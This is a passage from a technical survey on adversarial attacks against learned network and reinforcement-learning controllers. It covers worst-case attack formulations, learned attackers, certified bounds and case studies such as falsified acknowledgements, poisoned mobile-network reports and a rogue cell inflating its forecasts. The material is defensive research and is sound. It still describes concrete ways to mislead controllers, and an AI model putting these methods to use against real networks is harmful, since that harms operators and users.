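Both claims contain the phrase "for every", but the first applies it only inside each ball and then averages over a sample. Uesato and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Expected risk is the average loss over inputs drawn from the data, and worst-case risk is the highest loss on any input that could occur. Local adversarial risk lies between them and is the average, over sampled inputs, of the highest loss near each one. They treat local risk as a practical stand-in for worst-case risk, which is always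 at least as high, and note that local risk certifies a model only at a fixed set of points.

Standard robustness evaluation averages over test inputs, which makes a large difference if the attacker can choose the starting input. The top model on RobustBench fails on about 26% of the test images, so an attacker who can choose the image can pick one of those. It is fair to leave this choice out of the evaluation when the attacker can only alter photographs it did not choose. But a dishonest receiver does have this choice, because it writes the whole acknowledgement.

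A classifier with a perfect robustness score on CIFAR-10 would still be untested on most inputs. The perturbation balls around the 10,000 test images cover less than one part in 10^3600 of all possible images. Nearly all the rest are meaningless static, and it doesn't matter how a photo classifier labels static. But a controller has to act on whatever its attacker sends, including the equivalent of static.

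The claims also define failure differently. A classifier fails when its output is wrong, and the tester needs the small ball to know which output is right. Whether a controller fails depends on a safety property, such as the buffer never overflowing, so its designer doesn't need to know the right sending rate for a false report. This removes one of the main reasons for keeping changes small.

Robustness is harder to test in a controller than in a classifier because the effects of an attack pass through the plant at every step, whereas a classifier's answer to one image has no effect on the next. For a network controller, the function under attack includes router queues and other people's traffic, which provide no gradient and behave partly at random. RobustBench (Croce et al.) excludes classifiers with zero gradients or random behaviour because standard attacks are unreliable on them, so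 an engineer can't expect a trustworthy score from running AutoAttack on a live network.

| | Standard robustness test | Worst-case controller claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input | A clean input sampled from a dataset | None on the channels the attacker writes; the honest reading on the others |
| Allowed change | At most ε from the clean input | Any admissible report, however far from the truth |
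| Time | One input | Every step of a sequence |
| Feedback | None | Each action changes the plant and later observations |
| What counts as failure | A wrong class, or an output that moves too far | The plant enters a bad state |
| What a pass shows | The attacks tried found no error near the sampled inputs | No admissible sequence leads to a bad state, if the model of the plant is right |

### A link where the two claims disagree

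It would be convenient if one claim implied the other. A small example shows that neither does.

A link carries 10 packets per step and has a buffer for 20 more. The controller receives a reported delay d between 0 and 12, measured in tenths of a step. Since 10 packets take one step to send, an honest report equals the number of packets waiting in the buffer, up to the maximum of 12. The controller sends 12 − d packets. This example allows fractions of a packet to keep the arithmetic simple.

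This works well when the reports are accurate. The buffer starts empty, so the controller sends 12 packets and 2 of them have to wait. The next report is 2, so the controller sends 10, and the queue stays at 2 from then on.

The local test changes a clean reading by up to 0.5, and the controller fails at that reading if its rate moves by more than 1 packet. The rate moves by exactly as much as d does, so it never moves by more than 0.5, and the controller scores 100% on any set of clean readings. A stronger attack could not lower that score, because this limit holds for every change of up to 0.5.

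If an attacker reports d = 0 at every step, which is a valid reading, the controller sends 12 packets each step, the link carries 10, and the queue grows by 2. The buffer is full after ten steps, and the link then discards 2 packets per step. The controller has a perfect local score but still violates a property that forbids overflow.

The damage here depends mostly on how much the attacker can understate the delay. If it understates the delay by 0.5 at every step indefinitely, the queue settles at 2.5 packets instead of 2. To overflow the buffer, the attacker must be able to understate the delay by more than 10 out of a possible 12. A tester would have to make the perturbation ball almost as wide as the whole range to find the overflow.

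A second controller reverses the result. It sends 6 packets when d is 5 or more and 9 when d is below 5. Near that threshold, a change of 0.5 in d can move the rate by 3 packets, so the controller fails the local test there. If the clean readings are spread evenly from 0 to 12, about one in twelve is close enough to fail, and the score is about 92%. If the tester takes all of the readings from around 5, the score is 0%.

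But this controller never sends more than 9 packets per step over a link that carries 10, so a buffer that starts empty stays empty for every sequence of reports, however long. The sudden jump therefore cannot cause overflow. An attacker can still hold the rate down to 6, so the controller would fail a property that required at least 8 packets per step.

### Readings that no link produces

Another problem with applying PGD to a controller is that it treats the inputs as separate numbers and may change them in combinations that can't occur. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) raise this objection about Sage, a congestion controller that learned from recordings of handwritten ones. Sage's observation has 69 components, and PGD can raise two of them, the delivery rate and the loss rate, until they imply a fully used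 link with massive queue drops but no congestion, a state that no real bottleneck queue produces.

Hè and colleagues add that an attack in a closed loop is realistic only if some run of the whole system produces the entire sequence of observations, so checking each observation separately is not enough. They therefore search over network conditions, such as bandwidth and packet loss, and use an emulated network to generate the observations.

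The objection is decisive for a truthful attacker, who can only change the network, but much weaker for a channel attacker, who writes the observations. For example, a receiver could acknowledge some packets early and withhold acknowledgements for others that arrived safely. The sender might then record fast delivery and heavy loss on an idle link. The protocol may permit these observations even though they don't match what happened on the link.

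Even a dishonest receiver can't produce some combinations of inputs, because the sender does part of the calculation. Aurora's latency ratio can't fall below 1, since the current interval counts towards the minimum. An attack that sets the ratio to 0.9 therefore tests an input that no acknowledgement can create. Similarly, adding 1 ampere to each of the three electricity meters' readings is a tiny change, but it breaks the equation that the gateway checks.

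A perturbation ball may contain inputs that the attacker cannot send and leave out distant ones that it can. Making the ball bigger adds the missing inputs but does not remove those the attacker cannot send.

### What small-ball tests are good for

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint, arguing that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to a specific security problem. They asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over and doesn't need to make imperceptible changes to pixels.

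"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" arranges attackers by how much freedom they have over the input. The most restricted attacker must produce an input indistinguishable from a given original. Someone streaming a pirated sports match has more freedom, and can crop or recolour the picture as long as viewers will still watch it. A spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

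An attacker who manipulates a learned controller's observations is close to the thief's end of this range. Nobody checks whether Aurora's latency ratio looks natural, so a false value doesn't have to resemble the true one.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-ball threat model is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well. They defend it because it is precise enough to measure, and because a learned model that fails in a small ball will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

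This defence is persuasive for a spam filter or a malware detector, where the wrong answer is itself the harm. For a controller, it holds only if the attacker can produce the altered inputs and the resulting change in output harms the plant. An attacker cannot produce a latency ratio of 0.9, for example. The second controller on the toy link fails the local test, but no attacker can make it overflow the buffer, because the link has room for either sending rate. A controller can therefore be safe without being robust in a small ball around each input.

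These tests are easier to justify as diagnostics. Chen and colleagues tamper with one signal, the minimum round-trip time, because both learned and handwritten congestion controllers rely on it. They give the adversary the same bounds each time, so they can compare how much different designs depend on that measurement. The comparison is useful even if no real attacker would stay within those bounds.

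Unrealistic examples may also help in training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studied text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. Training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protected models against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. None of the three tasks involves a closed loop, so it is unclear how far the result extends to controllers.

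If a 1% change in the reported delay halves a controller's sending rate, the controller probably has a flaw worth fixing. Whether an attacker can use that flaw to overflow the buffer depends on the link's capacity, the buffer's size and how long the attacker can keep falsifying the reports.

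## What is the worst an attacker can do over many steps?

On the toy link, one false report of zero delay did little harm, but ten in a row filled the buffer. An attacker who plans ahead can do more damage than one who always sends whichever false report does the most immediate harm. Planning ahead may even mean sending an accurate report now, because the controller's response will put the plant in a state where the next false report does more damage.

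### The attacker's own control problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation a precise model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a probability p(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action. The new model adds an attacker, written as a function ν. At every step:

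1. the plant is in its true state s
2. the attacker picks a report ν(s) from a permitted set B(s)
3. the policy picks an action a with probability π(a|ν(s))
4. the plant moves on from s, not from ν(s), with probability p(s′|s, a)

In the earlier notation, s is x_t and ν(s) is o_t. B(s) is a set of permitted reports, unrelated to B, the set of bad states.

Once an operator has installed a policy, it stays fixed, and from the attacker's side it is just another part of the plant. The attacker's state is s, its action is the report it sends, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. That is an ordinary Markov decision process, so finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy can still expect from state s under the best attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state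 through the values of the states that follow it:

V(s) = min_{o ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|o) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to any initial guess for V converges to the solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They also prove that at least one optimal attack is a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising.

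The same equation can test for safety. If entering a bad state gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and everything else gives 0, then V(s) is 0 exactly when no permitted attack can take the plant from s to a bad state.

### A link with two states

Suppose a link's queue is either clear or full, and a controller can send fast or slow.

| True state | Action | Units delivered (reward) | Next state |
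|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 2 | Full |
| Clear | Slow | 1 | Clear |
| Full | Fast | 0 | Full |
| Full | Slow | 1 | Clear |

With accurate reports, the best policy sends fast when the report is "clear" and slow when it is "full". With γ = 0.9, this policy's discounted return is 15.26 from a clear start and 14.74 from a full one.

The attacker can now send either report in either state. A short-sighted attacker on a clear link reports "full", because the controller then delivers 1 unit instead of 2. The link stays clear, the attacker repeats the false report, and the controller still collects 1 per step, for a total of 10.

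The Bellman equation finds something much worse. In each line below, the first option is the report "clear" and the second is the report "full":

V(clear) = min(2 + 0.9 V(full), 1 + 0.9 V(clear))

V(full) = min(0 + 0.9 V(full), 1 + 0.9 V(clear))

If the initial guess is 0 for both, V(clear) goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2, and stays there, while V(full) stays at 0. The best attack is to report "clear" at every step. The first report is true and earns the controller 2 units, but it fills the queue. After that the report is false, so the controller keeps sending fast and nothing gets through. By letting the controller earn one extra unit at the first step, the attacker cuts the total from 10 to 2.

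### No policy is best from every starting state

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that when an attacker manipulates the observations, there may be no such policy among stationary Markov policies, which read only the latest observation and never change. A policy in this class may need to choose actions at random to do as well as possible, and even with randomness allowed, sometimes none is best from every state.

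Both failures occur in the two-state link. False reports cannot affect a policy that ignores its reports and sends fast with probability p. Such a policy collects 10(1 + p − 1.8p²) if the link starts clear and 10(1 + 0.8p − 1.8p²) if it starts full.

| Policy | From clear | From full |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reports, no attack | 15.26 | 14.74 |
| Follows the reports, best attack | 2 | 0 |
| Always slow, best attack | 10 | 10 |
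| Fast with probability 0.25, best attack | 11.38 | 10.88 |

Always sending slow is the best deterministic policy under attack, and the random policy beats it from both states. But the first formula peaks at p = 0.278 and the second at p = 0.222, so the policy that is best from a clear start is not the best from a full one. Using the reports doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker can repeat a single report forever and so hold the policy to one value of p.

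The difference is tiny here but large in the three-state counterexample that Zhang and colleagues use. The policy that is best without an attack is worth 100 from every state, but falls to 0 under attack. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss is worth 50 from every state. Always taking the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two, and no policy can do better from that one state without doing worse from at least one of the others.

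Few designers need a policy that is best from every starting state at once, so this theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) drops that requirement and proves that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy maximises the worst-case expected value. For example, if the two-state link is equally likely to start clear or full, the best policy by this measure sends fast with probability 0.25.

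Another reply is to restrict the attacker. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that the true state and the false one always have the same best action, so the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack. Its successor, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), argues that states that violate this assumption make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. That is plausible when the attacker can only adjust a few pixels, but it fails when the attacker can report a full queue as clear, because those two states require opposite actions.

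Even where a best defence exists, it may be hard to compute. The repeated calculation above is enough to find the best attack on a small plant. But *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best memoryless defence is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of controlling a plant through incomplete observations, which was already known to be hard.

### What limits the loss

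Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attacker can take from a given policy. If V_π(s) is the policy's value without an attack, then

max_s [V_π(s) − V(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{o ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|o))

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

Here max|R| is the largest reward in absolute value, and D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability under the two observations. It is 0 if the action probabilities are the same under both observations and 1 if no action is possible under both. The attacker can therefore do little harm to a policy whose action probabilities hardly vary over B(s).

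With γ = 0.99, though, the constant α is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards run from 0 to some maximum, the policy's whole value is at most 100 times that maximum, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. On the two-state link, the bound on the loss is 364, while the policy's value is only about 15. The bound also compares a policy's value under attack only with the same policy's value without an attack. A controller that always sends slow loses nothing to the attacker, but it performs poorly even without one.

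The bound is more useful as a guide to training. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalize the largest change in the policy's output over B(s), which they take to be a small ball. In a simulated walking task called Humanoid, the strongest of their attacks cut an ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884. The reward of a policy trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. Training on attacked observations, without the penalty, produced a policy that earned a reward of 234 even when it wasn't attacked.

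### Replacing the ball with the admissible set

The Bellman equation allows B(s) to be any set of reports, although most of this research assumes small perturbations, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*. In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, the attacker can report any state as any other. An engineer can therefore let B(s) be every report that is admissible when the plant is in state s.

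B(s) may depend only on the current state, so if a protocol compares a message with earlier ones, the engineer has to include the last accepted message in the state. If the policy uses several past observations, as Aurora does, the state must include those too. The equation still holds, but the number of states quickly becomes too large to solve it exactly.

Suppose now that the attacker can write every channel and that B(s) is the same full set in every state. The attacker can send one constant message forever, so the controller can't use what it reads to tell states apart. No policy can then guarantee more than the best blind policy, meaning one that takes no inputs. A designer can always choose that blind policy, so its guarantee is exactly the best possible against an unlimited attacker.

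For congestion control, that guarantee is poor. Suppose a link's capacity could be anything from 1.2 to 6 Mbit/s, the range on which Aurora trained. A sender that must never overload the link and can't use the reports has to stay at or below 1.2 Mbit/s, which wastes 80% of the fastest link. Zhang and colleagues' training penalty would have a similar effect, because a policy whose output must not vary over the full range of reports has to ignore them.

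A report is dependable evidence only to the extent that some states could not have produced it. Nonces and skipped packet numbers help by preventing a receiver from acknowledging packets it never got. The receiver then has fewer reports available when the link is dropping traffic, so B(s) is no longer the same in every state. A trusted channel limits the available reports more directly, by fixing part of the report to its true value.

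### Attackers that learn

A realistic plant has too many states to list, so researchers train a neural network to approximate the best attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their network received the true state and output a change to the observation, which the program then trimmed to fit within B(s). At each step, the attacker's reward was the negative of the controller's. The method, which later papers call SA-RL, doesn't require the controller's weights, but it needs the true state and a great many practice runs.

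In a test on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, an unattacked policy scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack stopped the robot and reduced the score to 268, while the learned attacker made the robot walk backwards and reduced the score to −872.

The same work introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which alternates between training the attacker against a frozen controller and training the controller against the frozen attacker. ATLA alone raised the memoryless Ant policy's worst score only to 33. Combining it with the smoothness penalty and a network with memory raised the worst score to 3,765.

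An SA-RL attacker has to choose a value for every number in the observation, and Ant's observation has 111. PA-AD, introduced in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), splits the task into two stages. A learned attacker chooses a target action for the controller, and a gradient calculation then looks for a permitted observation that brings the controller close to that action. For Aurora, the learned attacker would choose only one number, the desired change in sending rate. PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL in most tests, especially on Ant, but it requires the controller's weights. Its second stage also relies on B(s) being a small ball around the true state, so an admissible set with protocol checks and gaps would need a different search.

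A learned attacker can miss the worst case, just as an attack on an image classifier can. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) show that testing a defence against only a few attackers can be misleading. They trained six defences, then trained PA-AD attackers against each under 432 settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence overlapped little with those that worked best against another.

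They then tested every controller against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier work had used 30 to 200. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward of a controller trained with ATLA fell from 5,401 to 343. The reward of one trained with the smoothness penalty fell only from 4,903 to 3,796, but on another walking task it dropped from 6,129 to 401. Their own method, which estimates worst-case reward by reweighting ordinary training runs, scored highest under the worst attack on all three tasks they report, though it still lost more than half its reward on the task where the smoothness penalty's score dropped to 401.

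### What memory gives the defender

On the two-state link, sending fast always leaves the queue full and sending slow always leaves it clear, so a controller that remembers its last action can determine the state whatever the attacker reports. If it starts slow and then alternates, it collects 14.74 from either starting state. The best memoryless policies, described earlier, collect about 11.

The general reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that against a fixed attacker the controller's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each true state produces observations with certain probabilities. The best policies for such problems usually depend on the history of observations and actions. In a small grid world, an attacker who could shift the reported position by one cell made a memoryless agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with eight internal memory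 states reached the goal almost as well as if there had been no attack. But that result is for one fixed attacker, and a new attacker could train against the policy with memory.

Memory does not protect a controller without suitable training. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary network with memory scored slightly worse under attack than one without (−886 against −660). With ATLA training, memory helped on all four robots tested.

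Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use memory more explicitly. Their controller keeps a belief set M_t of every state the plant could be in. After each action, it works out which states the plant could reach from M_t, then discards those that are inconsistent with the new report:

M_{t+1} = {states reachable from M_t after action a_t} ∩ B_ε(o_{t+1})

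B_ε(o) is the ball of radius ε around the report, since the true state must lie within ε of it. For a general admissible set, the controller would use every state in which the attacker could have sent that report. It then chooses the action whose worst outcome over the belief set is best:

a = argmax_a min_{s ∈ M} Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s.

On the two-state link with an unlimited attacker, the controller can't use the reports to rule out any state, so M starts as {clear, full}. With the unattacked values for Q, sending slow is worth 14.74 in either state. Sending fast is worth 15.26 if the queue is clear but only 13.26 if it is full, so the controller sends slow. M then contains only "clear", and from then on the controller always knows the state from its model of the plant alone. A real link also carries other people's traffic, so the set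 of reachable states stays large and the belief is much less precise.

Sun and Zheng tested a version for numerical observations in a grid world with continuous positions, under a large perturbation. Choosing pessimistically and using the belief together scored 176, compared with −71 for pessimism alone and 46 for the belief alone.

In that experiment, a neural network trained on random runs estimated the belief set, so the true state could fall outside it. Sun and Zheng prove a limit on the loss from pessimism for an idealised version of the method, but the proof assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state. The limit also grows in proportion to ε, so it is useless when the attacker can report any value in the range. The method needs an attack-free environment for training, and Sun and Zheng leave open how well an attacker could manipulate the belief itself.

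For video games, a diffusion model, a type of image generator, replaces the belief network and cleans up the attacked frames. This works well partly because pixel noise produces frames that the game could never show. Such a filter can't correct a receiver that falsely reports the figures of an idle link, because a link that really is idle would produce the same figures.

### Certified lower bounds on reward

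An attack can only show that a policy's worst case is at least as bad as the result of that attack. A certified lower bound on reward is a proof that the worst case is no worse than a given figure. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered such a bound impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks, because the plant's behaviour is too complex to analyse. Later researchers certified reward without that analysis by adding random noise to the observations and sampling whole episodes.

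Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the approach to policies that should avoid bad outcomes as well as do well on average. For a total reward X, they certify

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X]

With β below 0, a policy whose reward varies widely scores lower than a steady one with the same average.

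The policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it acts. If an attacker shifts an observation by at most ε, the total variation distance between the noisy observation's distributions with and without the shift is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound is 0.38 when ε equals σ, and 0.997 when ε is six times σ. The method then computes the lowest score possible under any distribution of episodes within that distance of the unattacked one. It needs only sampled episodes, not equations for the plant.

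The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- The policy really does add the noise when it is in use.
- The attacker has one budget ε for the whole episode. If it spreads a budget of 1 evenly over 100 steps, it can shift each observation by only 0.1 under the Euclidean norm.
- The attacker perturbs only the initial state.
- The sampled episodes are representative, which gives the bound 99% confidence rather than certainty.

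Li and colleagues justify the third assumption by noting that an early change affects everything after it. They also cite a 2021 proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that, for policies with Gaussian noise, an attack can be converted into one that uses its whole budget at the start. But no protocol limits the total size of a receiver's false reports. As ε grows, the distance approaches 1 and the certificate guarantees little more than the lowest possible score. Even a good score wouldn't rule out an occasional overflow. Ruling that out requires a proof about the plant's states.

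In the experiments, policies trained to be moderately averse to risk usually had higher certified bounds than policies trained on average reward alone, even when the certificate measured only the average. With too much aversion, the bounds fell again. In one test, a machine wears out, and an early repair costs 2 while a forced repair at the end costs 5. Li and colleagues explain that a risk-averse policy repairs the machine when it is less worn, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision. A very risk-averse policy is also hard to mislead because, like the sender that always goes slow, it makes little use of what it observes, but it repairs far too often.

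## What have attacks on learned controllers found?

Researchers have attacked learned controllers in congestion control, video streaming, mobile networks, robotics and board games, and have usually found conditions in which the controller does badly. Some falsified the controller's readings, while others left the readings accurate and changed the network or the opponent's moves. Most limited the attacker in ways that no protocol enforces, so their figures are not worst cases for a real system.

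### Falsifying one reading

In CCLab's first test, Chen and colleagues falsified only the minimum round-trip time, which a sender uses to judge how much of the current delay comes from queues. The attacker, a learned agent, can multiply this reading by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 at every interval. They attacked two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy (which uses formal verification during training), and two handwritten ones, Vegas and BBR. Vegas slows down when delay rises. BBR estimates the link's bandwidth and minimum round-trip time and sets its rate from them.

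The first version of this agent received the negative of the reward that Orca and Canopy use. Its results were hard to interpret. It lengthened queues for the learned controllers but lowered both utilisation and delay for BBR and Vegas, and a sender that uses less of the link normally gets shorter queues. Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded a second agent for low utilisation and penalised it whenever queueing delay fell below its normal level.

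Against this agent, Canopy's utilisation fell by about 3 percentage points, Orca's by 8, Vegas's by just over 10 and BBR's by 15. With a limit of 5% instead of 50%, BBR's fell by 4.5 points and the others' by less than 1. On bandwidth recordings from real mobile networks, with the 50% limit, the learned controllers again lost the least.

Canopy's result may be partly due to its longer queue. Even without an attack, its packets waited 19 milliseconds on average, compared with 3 to 6 for the other three controllers. A queue keeps the link busy when the sender briefly slows down, so it is harder to cut the throughput of a controller that tolerates more delay.

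Chen and colleagues intend this test only as a diagnostic, and its figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a dishonest receiver could do. A receiver that holds back acknowledgements can raise the measured minimum by more than 50%, but doing so also affects other readings.

### Changing the link

CCLab's second test leaves the readings accurate and lets the agent set the link's bandwidth, between 1 and 96 Mbit/s. With no other limit, the agent kept jumping between the extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues then capped the average change per step at 48 Mbit/s, a loose limit that still lets the bandwidth rise or fall by half its range at every step.

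They trained one agent against each of six controllers, kept the worst bandwidth trace that each agent produced, and ran every controller on all six traces. The baseline was each controller's performance on random traces within the same limits. In the table below, LP is a protocol for background transfers that gives way to other traffic early, and Illinois is a handwritten controller that uses both delay and loss.

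| Controller | Type | Utilisation lost with a false minimum round-trip time (±50%) | Utilisation lost on the worst bandwidth trace | Controller that the worst trace targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 2.6 points | 7.0 points | Canopy |
| Orca | Learned | 7.7 | 12.1 | Illinois |
| Vegas | Handwritten | 10.6 | 16.7 | Vegas |
| BBR | Handwritten | 14.7 | Not tested | |
| Illinois | Handwritten | Not tested | 18.4 | Vegas |
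| CUBIC | Handwritten | Not tested | 18.8 | Vegas |
| LP | Handwritten | Not tested | 29.6 | Canopy |

The learned controllers did better in both tests, although most papers on this subject report their failures. Orca and Canopy changed their congestion windows much more sharply than the handwritten controllers, which let them follow the bandwidth as it rose and fell. LP, by contrast, cut its window after delay had built up over several cycles and then grew it back too slowly to use the next burst of capacity. Chen and colleagues had instead expected that smoother behaviour might explain the learned controllers' better results.

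Following its readings closely helps a controller when they are accurate but could hurt it when someone falsifies them. We can't tell whether it does from a test that falsifies only one of several readings.

Canopy had the longest queueing delay of the six controllers on all six traces. On the trace built against CUBIC, Canopy's packets waited 79 milliseconds on average, compared with 44 for CUBIC's. The agents were rewarded for leaving the link idle, with delay as a side condition, so nobody has yet searched this set-up for the longest possible queue. If the safety property is that a buffer never overflows, the table's ranking by utilisation is little help in judging which controller is safer.

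Chen and colleagues also used the traces to retrain Orca. When one training trace in five was adversarial, link utilisation on the trace built against the original Orca rose from 85.5% to 91.7%. A new adversarial agent trained against the retrained Orca might undo some of that gain. When four training traces in five were adversarial, the retrained controller used only 34% of the link on random traces.

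Handwritten protocols also have hidden failures. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searched for network conditions that hurt the versions of TCP in the Linux kernel, none of which is learned. The attacker chooses the bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbit/s), the latency (5 to 100 milliseconds), how long each setting lasts and the queue length. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging traces, recombines them and randomly alters them.

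To avoid rewarding the attacker for simply cutting the link, Ahmed and colleagues score each trace by how much worse the target does than a reference protocol under the same conditions:

score = (reference − target) / max(reference, target)

One study tested 17 protocols against one another under two performance measures, one that counts only throughput and one that also counts delay. Its search found a harmful trace in 448 of the 544 pairings.

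One trace kept latency high for about a second and then suddenly lowered it, so later packets overtook earlier ones. BBR resent a packet that wasn't lost, and the Linux kernel then mishandled the acknowledgement number. The receiver kept requesting a packet it already had until the sender's timer ran out. This bug was in the surrounding software rather than in BBR's rule for choosing a rate. Similarly, a proof about a neural network alone would not rule out bugs in the software around it.

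### Regret and avoidable failures

AdvNet's score depends on the choice of reference protocol. ReGuard, the system that Hè and colleagues built for learned controllers, compares the controller with the best of several references instead. The difference is called regret:

R(e) = max_{π′ ∈ Π} J(π′; e) − J(π; e)

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, π is the learned controller, Π is the set of reference policies and J is expected total reward. Suppose that on a nearly dead link the best reference earns 5 and the learned controller earns 4, while on a healthy link they earn 90 and 40. A search for the lowest reward picks the nearly dead link, where even the best reference earns little, while a search for the highest regret picks the healthy link, where the controller earns 50 less than the best reference.

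ReGuard uses established handwritten methods as the references. For Sage, the congestion controller that learned from recordings, these are BBR, CUBIC and NewReno. A learned agent chooses the link's bandwidth, loss and delay, and ReGuard runs Sage and the three references on separate copies of that link. The attack therefore changes the plant, which here is the link, but leaves the observations accurate.

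Hè and colleagues also tested Pensieve, which picks the quality of each piece of a streamed video, and Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers. They summarise the losses as 43% to 64% of achievable performance, from Park's average of 43.5% to Sage's of 63.8%. Pensieve's performance gap, which they give on a logarithmic scale, was over 5,000 times its gap under normal conditions. Random search did fairly well against Sage, with an average loss of 41%, but found very little wrong with Park.

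The failures have recognisable causes. When a link fell from 150 to 5 Mbit/s, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took about 9 seconds to regain half of what it had lost, compared with 50 milliseconds for BBR. Park sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle for 98% of Park's decisions.

ReGuard then adds rules that correct the controller in states like these. It compares the controller's actions with those of the reference that did best and learns when the controller should be more or less aggressive. In all other states the controller acts as before. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap in the three systems. Hè and colleagues then repeated the search against the protected controllers, each time relearning all the rules from the old and new failures together. After three rounds, Sage's average loss was 3.8% under a fresh search,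 which is stronger evidence than a test on old traces.

But the rules use the same observations as the controller. One rule makes Sage send faster when loss has surged but round-trip times and the delivery rate are low. If the readings are accurate, this pattern suggests that Sage has overreacted to random loss. A dishonest receiver could try to create the same pattern on a congested link by acknowledging some packets early and never acknowledging others. Missing acknowledgements would then raise the sending rate, and the nonce defence for TCP relied on this never happening. Hè and colleagues did not design these rules to stop an attacker who writes the observations, and there is no reason to expect that they would.

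ReGuard also comes with a certificate, and the word could mislead. If ẽ is the worst scenario that the search returns, the theorem says

R(ẽ) ≥ max_e R(e) − ε − δ

where ε is how far the search fell short of the best possible search and δ is how far the handwritten references fall short of the best policy in Π. The scenario ẽ is a concrete failure, so the controller's true worst case is at least that bad. This bounds the failure from below. A safety proof needs a bound from above, and the inequality provides one only if somebody knows ε and δ. The theorem assumes values for them and does not supply a way to measure them.

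Even exact regret would not measure safety. If a sudden loss of capacity makes every reference policy overflow the buffer, the learned controller can overflow it too and still have zero regret.

### False reports in mobile networks

In Open RAN, phones and cells report measurements to a shared controller. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, consider an attacker who alters these reports between the base station and the controller, or who has taken over part of the base station. In an emulated network with 50 phones and three base stations, they replaced some phones' reports with random values drawn from a distribution fitted to each phone's real data, after scaling its mean and covariance up by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

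They estimated the harm by reasoning about each use of the reports, and didn't measure what the false values did to the network. The most serious cases are traffic steering, where phones could move to the wrong cell, and energy saving, where the controller could switch off cells that people are using.

In tests, a neural network detected between 62% and 99% of the false reports, and it did best with long sequences and large scaling factors. An attacker could therefore avoid detection more often by scaling the reports less. The detector took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a control loop that runs once a second but too slow for one that runs every 10 milliseconds, the shortest interval these controllers support.

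Testing with random values also reveals little about an attacker with a goal. In *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's goal is financial. Several operators may share a network, and an operator can earn money for each phone that its cell serves, so the attacking cell falsifies its own performance reports to attract more phones.

The controller in this study forecasts the quality a phone would get from each neighbouring cell and moves the phone if another cell has a better forecast. The attacker trains its own copy of the forecasting model and uses it to find small changes to the cell's reports that raise the forecast to a higher category, such as from "average" to "good". The attacker then sends the altered reports to the real controller.

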